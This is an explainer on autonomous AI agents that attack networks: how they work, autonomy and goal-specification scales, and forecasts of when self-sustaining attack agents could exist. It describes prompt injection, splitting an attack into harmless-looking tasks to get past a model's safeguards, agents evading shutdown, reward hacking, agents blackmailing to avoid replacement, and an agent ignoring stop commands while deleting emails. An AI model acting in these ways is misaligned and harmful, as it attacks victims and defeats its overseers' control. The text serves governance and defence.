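# Autonomous AI agents that attack chosen targets: how they work, what they have done and how to govern them

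## What is an autonomous offensive AI agent?

An autonomous offensive AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out the steps of an attack with little or no human direction. The target is usually a computer network, though it can also be a person. Normally an operator sets the agent up, gives it a goal and launches it. The agent then decides which machine to probe, what to try there and what to do when an attempt fails. AI developers now report attacks of this kind on real targets. The hostile goal doesn't have to come from the operator. In July 2026, agents under test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

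### Agents and scaffolds

Today's agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce text and computer code. On its own, a model answers a question in one pass and stops. An agent connects the model to tools, such as a web browser or a command line. It plans, acts, checks the result and repeats until it judges the task done. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) divides one turn of this loop into eight stages, from reading the request to reflecting on the outcome, and notes that simple agents skip some of them. The feedback from each result is important in an attack because the agent can use a rejected password or a crashed program to plan its next attempt.

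The scaffold is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, records what has happened so far and controls when the loop ends. It can also divide the work among several agents, with one planning and others executing. The scaffold can also affect whether the model refuses a task. Shahriar and colleagues found that several research systems completed offensive tasks that the underlying model refused when a person asked for them directly.

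### How an intrusion proceeds

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets people do things they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's records. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses such a flaw. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed, so defenders have no patch to install. An intrusion is unauthorised entry into a computer system and whatever the intruder does there. It may require several exploits, or none if the attacker has a stolen password.

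Security specialists often describe an intrusion with the Cyber Kill Chain, a seven-stage model from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, explain the stages along these lines:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker gathers information about the target, such as which of its machines face the internet and who works there.
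2. Weaponisation: the attacker prepares an exploit or a malicious file to suit the weaknesses that turned up.
3. Delivery: the attacker gets it to the target, for instance in a deceptive email.
4. Exploitation: the malicious code makes use of the vulnerability and gives the attacker a first foothold.
5. Installation: the attacker plants software that keeps the way in open.
6. Command and control: the compromised machine opens a channel through which the attacker can send it orders.
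7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the intrusion was for, such as stealing data or shutting a system down.

The organisation MITRE maintains a more detailed scheme called ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The version in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) has 15 tactics and 222 techniques for business networks.

Both schemes describe what an attacker does, but not who or what decides to do it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by staff of the AI company Anthropic, used the company's own risk scale to score 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. An account with the maximum score belonged to the group behind an espionage campaign, yet that group had used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. The difference was that an agent had combined the group's techniques into a single operation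 and decided along the way what to do next, and ATT&CK had no entry for that.

### From the Morris worm to language-model agents

Programs that attack without a human operating them are much older than language models. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released an experimental program that copied itself from computer to computer through a security flaw. Within hours it had hit an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 machines then on the internet, according to *The 1988 Morris worm, the internet's first cyberattack*, an account by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The program spread faster than Morris intended and kept reinfecting the same computers, which slowed them severely. He and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for stopping it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Morris became the first person convicted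 under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986.

The Morris worm needed no human after launch, and its maker could not call it back, but it was not an autonomous agent in the sense used here. A worm is a program that spreads by copying itself, and in the classic kind the author has made every decision in advance. Morris wrote his for computers running a particular version of the Unix operating system, and it could not infect any others. An agent that encountered a different system could look for another way in. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction between older security automation, which follows predefined workflows until a person updates the rules, and agents that revise their actions as results come in.

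A more flexible kind of machine appeared in public on 4 August 2016, when the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven computer systems competed for nearly twelve hours on an isolated network, running software that nobody had analysed before. Each had to find and repair flaws while looking for weaknesses in its opponents. DARPA's aim was defensive, as it wanted machines that could find and patch flaws in seconds instead of months. It named Mayhem, a system from the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, the preliminary winner (*“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge*, 2016).

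Mayhem then played against human teams at the DEF CON hacker conference, where the organisers had to adopt DARPA's competition format so that it could take part. It finished last, though at times it was ahead of some of the human teams. These machines produced attacks that no programmer had spelled out, but only in an environment built for them. Dubber and Lazar point out that success in such a tidy setting is a poor guide to performance on real networks, which are messier.

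Language models widened the range of material a machine could work with, from program code to staff directories and error messages in plain English. In March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, free software that lets a model split a goal into smaller tasks and work through them with tools. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) dates the first paper on language models in penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses) to that July. In that paper, *Getting pwn'd by AI*, Happe and Cito (2023) connected OpenAI's model GPT-3.5 to a deliberately vulnerable simulated computer. Their program ran the actions the model suggested and fed the machine's state back to it, without a person in between. They presented the model as a sparring partner for human testers and the results as promising. In a second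 study that October, Happe and colleagues found that models struggled with complex, multi-step attacks and that high-level guidance mattered a great deal.

### What the term leaves out

A person who asks a chatbot for help with an attack is not running an autonomous offensive agent. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) describes a wartime volunteer who has a language model draft a program for flooding a target with traffic, edits the draft and launches the attack from a personal computer. The volunteer chooses the target and carries out the attack, though the model shapes its content.

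Much criminal use of AI is still closer to this. Of the accounts that Guru and colleagues examined, 69% used the model to develop attack capabilities, mostly malicious software, and only 6.5% used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to others inside a network. The sample includes only accounts that one company had banned and that investigators had enough detail on, so these proportions can't be generalized to all attackers. Four in five of these accounts had misused Claude Code, which is itself an agent for writing software, but an agent counts as an autonomous offensive agent only if it acts on the target and chooses the steps there.

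Ordinary assistants can also do harm when someone else's instructions reach them. A language model receives both information and instructions as text, so a sentence hidden in a web page or an email can pass for a request from the user, a trick called prompt injection. In *When AI Agents Attack*, Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) give the example of a company's agent that collects reports about security threats and comes across a page with hidden text telling it to extract passwords and send them to an outside server. The agent belongs to the victim, and the person who wrote the hidden text chose the attack. The line between a hijacked assistant and an offensive agent is not always clear. Shahriar and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and Tiwari in which a malicious instruction copied itself from one connected agent to the next, much like a computer worm. And if the hidden text only sets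 a goal and leaves the means to the assistant, the assistant works as an offensive agent even though it doesn't belong to the attacker.

Finally, "autonomous weapon" usually refers to a physical machine such as an armed drone. The most commonly cited definition, according to *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), is the US Defense Department's: a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Taken alone, those words would also cover software. Other definitions exclude it. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) examines one that requires the system's purpose to be exerting kinetic force, meaning physical force against an object or a human being.

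Dubber and Lazar compare a single runaway drone to an industrial accident, because it runs out of fuel and ammunition. Software, they argue, needs neither and can copy itself. An agent still needs computers to run on, though, and a capable model needs powerful ones. An agent can also cause physical damage through software alone, by taking over the control system of a factory or a power station.

### Degrees of autonomy

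Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea work. Four levels are enough to grade automation in attacks on computers.

| Degree | What the AI system does | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Suggests steps or drafts code | Carries out the attack | The volunteer described by Saito and colleagues, who edits and launches a drafted program |
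| Acts with approval | Proposes each step and runs it after a yes | Accepts or rejects every step | A politically motivated hacker in a scenario by Saito and colleagues, who reviews each exploit before the agent uses it |
| Acts with occasional human decisions | Runs long stretches of the operation | Decides at a few critical points | The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, where AI did an estimated 80–90% of the work, as Csernatoni and Pawlak report |
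| Acts alone | Plans and executes from start to finish | Sets a goal and launches | A hacker in another scenario by Saito and colleagues, who only configures a group of agents and starts it |

The term autonomous offensive agent covers systems that act alone and those that act with occasional human decisions.

Such a scale measures an agent's authority, not its skill. Shahriar and colleagues, whose own version has four levels, point out that the same model can power both an adviser and a fully autonomous system, and that the two may differ only in whether a human approves an action before it runs. They placed 39 of 47 offensive research systems at the top level, compared with 5 of 35 defensive ones. Their preferred explanation is that the acceptable risk differs, because a defensive agent that wrongly disconnects a server disrupts the organisation it protects, while experimental attack agents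 often work in sealed test environments. Since the figures cover only research systems, they do not show how much autonomy criminals or states give their agents.

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, would rate many of those systems as less autonomous. He reserves "autonomous" for systems that handle unforeseen situations without any compulsory human check, and he counts even a later review of results as human involvement. Shahriar and colleagues classify VulnBot, a research system in which several specialised agents test a network, as fully autonomous. Mayoral-Vilches rates it "semi-automated", the middle of a six-level scale he adapted from the one for self-driving cars, because a human must step in when something unusual happens. He also cites XBOW, a product whose developer advertised it as needing no human input, although the company's own staff reviewed its findings before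 submitting them.

He has a point about advertising, and his warning that buyers may relax their supervision too soon is fair. But his standard is too strict as a test for attacks, because its top level requires a system to handle every security task in all conditions, which no human hacker could do. Moreover, XBOW's reviewers checked reports after the machine had found the flaws. For the victim of an intrusion, it matters whether a person made the decisions between launch and harm, and a later review doesn't change who made them.

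An agent that needs human approval can still act practically alone if its user clicks "yes" to every proposal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) names its five levels after the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer) and raises the problem that approvers may stop paying attention and give meaningless approvals.

### Two names from the policy literature

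Policy writers have coined two terms for systems at the far end of this scale. A highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA (pronounced "hacka"), is a hypothetical AI system that could plan and carry out complex attacks on well-defended networks over weeks or months without continuous human oversight. It would be as capable as sophisticated criminal groups and possibly intelligence agencies. To qualify, a system must at least match an operation on which ten experienced hackers spend several months and up to $1 million. It must also be able to sustain itself, which includes setting up its own infrastructure, coordinating its copies, obtaining money and computing power, and avoiding shutdown. Csernatoni and Pawlak see these self-sustaining abilities as what could turn a useful tool into a persistent actor.

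The other term, military AI cyber agent or MAICA, comes from Dubber and Lazar, who define MAICAs as "fully autonomous AI agents that plan and execute cyber operations". Their definition emphasizes who builds the agent and sets no minimum skill or duration. They expect states to aim such agents at electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening to disrupt civilian life gives a government leverage over its rivals. In 2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous one. The two categories only partly overlap, since a criminal gang could own a HACCA with no military connection, and an army could field a MAICA that runs one short operation unaided, well below the HACCA threshold.

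## What does an agent need in order to carry out an attack alone?

To carry out an attack alone, an agent needs hacking skill and the ability to complete a long task without a person to catch its mistakes. A HACCA would also have to keep itself running without an operator to pay for its computers or restart it after a failure. Agents still fail at very long tasks, but the length they can manage is growing fast. If current trends continue, they could handle a month of skilled work, a rough threshold for a HACCA, between about September 2027 and August 2028. Those dates are based on well-defined tasks in which nobody works against the agent, so the ability to run a campaign against a well-defended network would probably come later.

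### Keeping a long task on course

On a long task, an agent must revise its plan as well as carry it out. Suppose testers hired by a company give an agent the goal of reaching a particular database on the company's network. The agent starts with a plan of intermediate goals, such as finding the machine that holds the database and getting an account that can read it. It takes one action and reads the result. If the result contradicts the plan, perhaps because the database has moved to another machine, the agent has to change the plan, because repeating the same action wouldn't help.

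Long tasks also require memory. A language model retains nothing from one call to the next. It works only with the text that the scaffold supplies, and that text can only be so long. An operation that lasts for days produces far more, so the scaffold has to supply the relevant parts of its record when they are needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of measurements from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives debugging a complex system as a typical multi-hour task. Each fix exposes new problems, which make sense only to someone who knows the earlier attempts. Similarly, during an intrusion, the agent may repeat a failed attempt if the record omits it, and if a guess is recorded as fact, every later step may rest on it.

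A scaffold can divide the work among several agents. A planning agent holds the goal and the record, and gives specialised agents narrower jobs, such as mapping the network or analysing a program's code. Each specialist starts with only the text it needs and returns a short result, and several can work at once. The drawback is that any detail a specialist leaves out of its result never reaches the planning agent.

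A well-designed scaffold can make up for a weaker model. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, the March 2026 report by Ee, Rosen and colleagues that introduced the term HACCA, cites an experiment by Singer and colleagues in which smaller models with a suitable scaffold outperformed larger ones at attacking networks of several machines. Better models still account for much of the progress on long tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the gains mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with improved reasoning and tool use.

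### Why length is the obstacle

Reliability matters so much because errors compound. If an attack has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole attack succeeds with probability pⁿ. Over 32 steps, the length of one simulated intrusion that researchers use as a test, an agent with a 95% chance of getting each step right completes the attack only 19% of the time. Raising that chance to 99% raises the completion rate to 72%.

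Recovering from mistakes helps even more. If the agent notices each failure and can try that step once more, and if the second try is independent of the first, the step fails only when both tries fail. For p = 0.95 that happens with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so each step now succeeds 99.75% of the time and the 32-step attack succeeds 92% of the time. An attack ten times as long is much harder in every case:

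| Chance that a step succeeds | All 32 steps succeed | All 320 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 19% | Less than one in ten million |
| 99% | 72% | 4% |
| 95%, with one independent retry | 92% | 45% |

By the same formula, an agent has even odds of finishing a task of about 14 steps if it is 95% reliable at each step, and about 69 steps if it is 99% reliable. Cutting the error rate to a fifth makes the tasks it can manage about five times as long, so a modest improvement in reliability can look like a large increase in ability.

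Real steps are not independent, however, so retries often help less than the formula predicts. METR tested an agent based on OpenAI's model GPT-5 on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying doesn't help when an agent lacks the skill for a step. Suppose the agent can't do one step in 40, and bad luck causes enough other failures to keep the average success rate per step at 95%. One retry per step then raises the chance of completing the 32-step attack to about 44%, compared with 92% in the table.

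One failure can also cause others. A wrong entry in the agent's record can spoil ten later steps, and a clumsy attempt can alert a defender, who then makes the next attempt harder. But the formula is too pessimistic in assuming a single fixed route. A network may offer several ways to reach the same machine, and an agent that revises its plan can go around a step it cannot complete.

Attackers can often tolerate failed attempts, too. An agent with a 19% success rate needs about five runs on average for each success, which may be good enough if runs are cheap and nobody notices the failures. Ee and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the expected cost per success as well as the success rate. They add that some actions, such as removing data from a network without setting off an alarm, allow only one try. Failing at one of these can end the whole operation.

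### Running without an operator

An agent may not need to keep itself running for a short attack. According to figures collected by Ee and colleagues, human attackers take about 48 minutes on average to get from the first machine to a second one, about three days to steal data and about four days to set off ransomware, which locks up files until the victim pays. An agent that finished within days could use computers its operator had set up in advance. Espionage can take much longer. The operation against customers of the software company SolarWinds lasted roughly 9 to 15 months.

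For a system that operates over such periods without support, Ee and colleagues list five capabilities besides hacking skill, which they call core tactics:

- Infrastructure: setting up and maintaining the computers, software and network connections on which the agent runs.
- Coordination, command and control: managing many copies of the agent and their tools, so that they share what they know and work towards the same objective.
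- Resources: obtaining the computing power and money that the operation consumes.
- Evasion: avoiding discovery, and staying in operation when somebody tries to shut the system down.
- Adaptation: improving its own abilities as defences change or the objectives become more ambitious.

An operator can do some of this work, such as providing the infrastructure before launch and restoring the system after a shutdown. But each intervention gives investigators another chance to trace the attack to a person, so operators have a reason to delegate more. A system without human support needs all five, whether its operator intended this or lost control of it. Adaptation matters most in that situation because no developer is supplying updates.

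Infrastructure may be the hardest of these to get. Ee and colleagues expect the first HACCA to need tens to hundreds of high-end AI processors. The files of a leading open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) take up roughly 150 to 800 gigabytes, about 100,000 times as much as WannaCry, a large piece of conventional malicious software. Files that large, and the heavy processor use needed to run the model, are difficult to hide on a victim's network. An agent that used an AI company's online service would avoid this problem, but the company could cut off its access if it detected the misuse. In evaluations that Black and colleagues published in 2025, agents could set up rented computers but failed completely at the identity checks that providers may require, though newer models may do better.

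These obstacles hinder small groups more than governments, which can buy the hardware. They also weaken with time. Ee and colleagues note that a single gaming processor can usually run a model as good as the best available 6 to 12 months earlier.

### When could such a system exist?

Forecasts of a HACCA's arrival rely on a measure called the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. To estimate it, METR pays professionals to do a large set of tasks and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as the human time rises. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures difficulty and is a poor guide to how long the agent works, since agents usually finish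 the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

Ee and colleagues estimated that HACCAs might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. As an illustrative target they chose a horizon of one month of work, which they counted as 192 hours. Then they extended two trends:

- On software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes, and horizons were doubling about every seven months. The target was 4.9 doublings away, which leads to the last quarter of 2028.
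- On cyber tasks, AISI had found a horizon of 1 hour 20 minutes, probably around mid-2025, with a doubling about every eight months. That leaves 7.2 doublings and leads to the second quarter of 2030.

The software trend has since outpaced this projection. At a doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached about 20 hours in November 2026. In METR's update that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours, with a doubling every 3.6 months. Some news reports gave higher figures. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports about a working week, although 27 hours is closer to three and a half working days.

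An increase from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours (a twelfth of a 2,000-hour year) requires log₂(167/27), or 2.6, doublings. Those doublings take about 9 months at METR's latest pace and about 21 months at the slower pace that Ee and colleagues used for cyber tasks. The table also shows two more demanding targets.

| Target | Doublings from 27 hours | Date at 3.6 months per doubling | Date at 8 months per doubling |
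|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 2.6 | September 2027 | August 2028 |
| Six months of work (1,000 hours) | 5.2 | Mid-2028 | Spring 2030 |
| Ten people for three months (5,000 hours) | 7.5 | Early 2029 | Late 2031 |

The last row is closest to the ten-hacker operation that a HACCA must at least match. It probably overstates the difficulty, because agents can divide the work as ten people do. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. The relevant horizon for a ten-person operation is therefore the length of its longest indivisible piece of work, which nobody has measured.

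The choice between the two paces matters as much as the choice of target. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR's doubling time was 196 days over 2019–2025 and 131 days since 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the later period. The newest figure, a doubling every 3.6 months (about 110 days), lies just inside that interval, so it fits the faster trend of recent years and doesn't by itself prove a further acceleration.

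According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

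### How far to trust the dates

An agent with a one-month horizon at 50% success would still fail half the time on month-long tasks. GPT-5.2's horizon was 6 hours 34 minutes at 50% success but only 55 minutes at 80%. If every step carried the same independent risk of failure, the 80% horizon would have been about two hours. The shortfall suggests that some fairly short tasks are beyond the model, as in METR's test of GPT-5. If the ratio between the two horizons stayed the same, requiring 80% reliability would delay each date in the table by 2.8 doublings, which is 10 months at the fast pace and nearly two years at the slow one.

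The measurements also have considerable error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would move the dates above by between 4 and 10 months. An error in the doubling time would matter more, because its effect grows with every further doubling.

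Some doublings are also harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes were scarcely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so part of the early growth in horizons may have required little improvement in the models. Going from 30 minutes to five hours was much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. How difficulty rises between a day and a month of work is unknown, because the task sets contain too few tasks of that length.

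A larger problem is that the tasks are unusually tidy. METR uses mostly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear instructions and results that a program can check, and it found that agents do worse on messier ones. For its November update, METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement. Models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work and none met the standard it expects of employees.

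Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues on these grounds that extrapolated horizons badly exaggerate what AI can do. He compares them with data OpenAI and Google have released about their internal work. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that the gap is widening.

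Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), citing OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. As a rough correction, this suggests a 50% horizon of about three hours on real work, instead of 27. A month of work is then 5.8 doublings away, which agents would reach in August 2028 at the fast pace and autumn 2030 at the slow one. Ee and colleagues gave almost exactly the same range, using other numbers.

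Attacks on computers fall between the two kinds of work. Many steps have a result that an agent can check at once, such as whether a password opens an account, and developers can train models well on such tasks. But judging whether a defender has noticed something, or whether to wait a week before the next move, is closer to the work that models still do poorly. Ee and colleagues point out that a HACCA becomes feasible only when all its necessary abilities are good enough, and that software benchmarks do not cover several of them, including long-term secrecy and strategy against an opponent.

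METR's tasks have no active defender. On a real network, people may change passwords, disconnect machines or plant false information while the agent is working, any of which can make its earlier findings useless. The published horizons don't account for this, and there is no good basis for calculating a correction.

2028–2030 is still a reasonable estimate for a full HACCA, but 2027 can no longer be ruled out. Models have also become better at simulated cyberattacks since Ee and colleagues wrote. By December 2026 two models had solved the hardest simulated network that AISI had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Serious harm could come before any system meets the full definition. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that it expects AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026).

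The first HACCA would probably depend on a model that its developer keeps under supervision, and others would have to wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. That wait is getting shorter. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

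## How are the agent's goals specified?

An agent's operator usually sets its goal with an instruction in ordinary language. The operator may specify the target machine and every step of the attack, or state only an aim and let the agent choose the victim. The agent decides whatever the operator leaves open, including limits on whom it may harm. But a hostile goal has little effect if the agent lacks the ability to pursue it. In 2023 a user told an agent to destroy humanity, and its only effect on the outside world was to post two tweets.

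### How a goal reaches an agent

The simplest way to set a goal is to write an instruction. The scaffold can include it in the model's input at every step, so one instruction can guide an operation that lasts for days.

Operators who repeat similar jobs can put standing instructions in a file that the scaffold loads whenever the agent starts work. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and extort money, potentially from at least 17 organisations in one month. The criminal's file contained a cover story, preferred methods of attack and a scheme for ranking victims. Anthropic calls it "simply a preferential guide", because the agent still decided how to get into each network, which data to take and how to word the demands.

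Operators can also configure an agent to respond to an event without a new order. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), a Russian espionage group set up a workflow that automatically rebuilt and redeployed its tools if security products detected them. Some personal assistants have a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes the agent at intervals to look for work. *CONTRA* (2026), a study that tested such assistants for harmful behaviour, reports that heartbeat runs were more likely to end in harmful actions than direct requests from a user. During heartbeat runs, the agents tended not to ask the user for confirmation, so they took dangerous actions without it.

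When a scaffold divides work among agents, most of them get their goals from another agent. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers' framework used the company's model Claude to split the attack into technical tasks, such as checking whether stolen passwords worked, and assign them to other copies of Claude. Help Net Security's *Chinese cyber spies used Claude AI to automate 90% of their attack* quotes Anthropic's explanation that each task looked legitimate in isolation. The copies that did the tasks could not see the wider purpose, so an agent can take part in an attack without having a hostile goal of its own. Outsiders can also give an agent goals, as they do with the hidden text that hijacks an assistant.

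Finally, training leaves a model with dispositions that no operator specified. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for succeeding at tasks. Csernatoni and Pawlak argue that this makes agents indifferent to the means they use. They cite work by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which agents with flexible tools exploited loopholes and got around the checks on their work. Scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

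Training can also affect which aims a model states. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model hostile in unrelated conversations. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) lists such models' answers when researchers asked about their goals without supervision, including accumulating personal power and taking over the world. Such questions tend to elicit dramatic answers, and a model that gives one may never act on it during ordinary tasks.

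Simulations by Lynch and colleagues are better evidence because the agents in them took actions. According to the summary in *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a fictional company gave each agent a goal, and the agent then discovered that the company was changing its strategy or planning to replace the agent. In many cases the agent defended its earlier goal against the company, sometimes by blackmail. An agent can therefore keep pursuing a goal after the people who set it have changed their minds.

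An agent may receive goals and rules in several of these ways at once, and the instructions can conflict. *CONTRA* reports that when a user's instruction contradicted the safety procedures in a tool's description, the assistant often followed the user without mentioning the conflict.

### The five levels of goal-specification granularity

Saito and colleagues use the term goal-specification granularity for how much of an operation the operator fixes at launch and how much the system decides afterwards. High granularity means that the operator has made most of the decisions in advance. Their five levels run from high to low, so Level 5 has the lowest granularity. (The paper itself once reverses this and calls a Level 5 operation the one with the highest.)

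As an invented example, suppose an activist group wants to stop a freight company from taking bookings.

| Level | What the operator fixes | What the group's instruction contains | What the system decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fully specified | Target, method and steps | The booking server, the flaw to use, the order of the steps and the time | Nothing important; it carries out the plan |
| 2. Method-specified | Target and type of method | The booking server, and an order to get in through a software flaw | Which flaw to use, and how |
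| 3. Target-specified | Target | The booking server and the effect the group wants | The method, such as a software flaw or a stolen password |
| 4. Scope-specified | A scope or class of targets | The company's name and the effect the group wants | Which of the company's machines to attack, and how |
| 5. Goal-specified | An objective | A wish for less freight traffic in the region | Which companies and machines to attack, and how |

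At Level 1 the system is little more than a script, so the plan fails if the company has repaired the flaw. At Level 3 the agent can look for another way into the same server. At Level 4 it can attack the payment system instead, if that would also stop the bookings, so the group no longer knows what kind of damage the attack will cause. At Level 5 the group doesn't know who will be harmed either. For example, the agent might decide that the best way to reduce freight traffic is to attack a port or a fuel supplier, neither of which the group had in mind.

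An operator may have little choice of level, because writing a Level 1 instruction requires detailed knowledge of the victim's network, which an outsider seldom has before the operation begins. Saito and colleagues also expect designs to move towards less specific human input, because developers build multi-agent systems to work from a goal.

Recent attackers have usually chosen their victims themselves. People set the targets in the trend that Anthropic described in September 2026. According to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, a person also chose the victim in a June ransomware attack in which an agent made the technical decisions. Such operations are at about Level 3 or 4.

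The scale wrongly assumes that operators always settle the target before the method. Robert Morris fixed the methods of his 1988 worm in advance but did not name its victims. Similarly, the extortionist's standing file described methods in detail, while the victims came from scans for vulnerable machines. Saito and colleagues would say that a worm's author chooses the targets by writing the rule for how it spreads. That is true of a fixed rule, but a file that an agent treats as guidance determines much less about who is attacked. Separate grades for target and method would describe both cases better.

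### Why granularity differs from autonomy and approval

Granularity describes what a person did before launch, and autonomy describes how independently the system works afterwards. The same agent can run at any of the five levels. A Level 1 attack on a timer may need no human after launch, even though the system makes no important decisions. An agent with a Level 5 goal may have to ask an operator before every step, in which case the operator approves a victim that the agent proposed.

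Approval during a run does not change the level, because it comes after the operator has configured the system. In Saito and colleagues' example, a hacker reviews each exploit before the agent uses it. The hacker has fixed the target and left the method to the agent, so the operation is Level 3 or 4 with or without the reviews. Saito and colleagues also expect such reviews to offer less protection as systems get better at generating the options and presenting them for approval.

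Many users already seem to treat approval as largely a formality. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may be harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic gave approval fatigue as a reason for introducing a mode that asks for permission less often.

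An agent can also lose instructions that its operator gave it at launch. Saito and colleagues describe a case from February 2026 in which a user asked an agent running on OpenClaw, a framework for personal assistants, to review an inbox and suggest deletions without acting on its own. The restriction disappeared when the software condensed the agent's record to save space. The agent began deleting emails and ignored repeated commands to stop until the user physically ended the process. Saito and colleagues class the incident as Level 5, which is doubtful because the user had named the inbox and forbidden independent action.

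An observer can judge granularity from the configuration alone, without waiting to see what the agent does. Saito and colleagues therefore propose that companies hosting agents record a granularity level for each launch. They found that none of the instruments they examined, such as ability tests and records of computing use, measure granularity. Their proposal would miss attackers who run an agent on their own hardware. It could also misjudge a Level 5 operation whose operator spreads the instructions over several calls, so the company would have to examine the whole sequence.

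### Where does Level 4 end?

The scheme is hard to apply to the paper's own main example. In the third scenario, a politically motivated hacker tells a group of agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of one military logistics provider, then leaves them to work on their own. Saito and colleagues state that the hacker has specified the target organisation, yet they put the operation at Level 5, where the system is supposed to select the targets.

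At Level 4, the operator names a scope and the system picks specific targets within it. In the example given for this level, the operator names a single military installation and the system decides which machines there to attack. A named company is a scope in the same sense, so a system told to attack one should also belong at Level 4.

Their classification would hold if "target" meant an installation. Their illustration of Level 5 names a logistics network and lets the system choose among its installations. A provider with several sites also leaves that choice open, so the third scenario would fit Level 5. But the level would then depend on how many sites the victim has. The instruction to stop the freight company's bookings would be Level 4 if the company had one depot and Level 5 if it had ten, even though the group had made the same decision.

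Saito and colleagues argue that the law of armed conflict can still deal with Levels 3 and 4, though with difficulty, and that one of its tests fails at Level 5. If their main example is really Level 4, the failure doesn't begin at Level 5.

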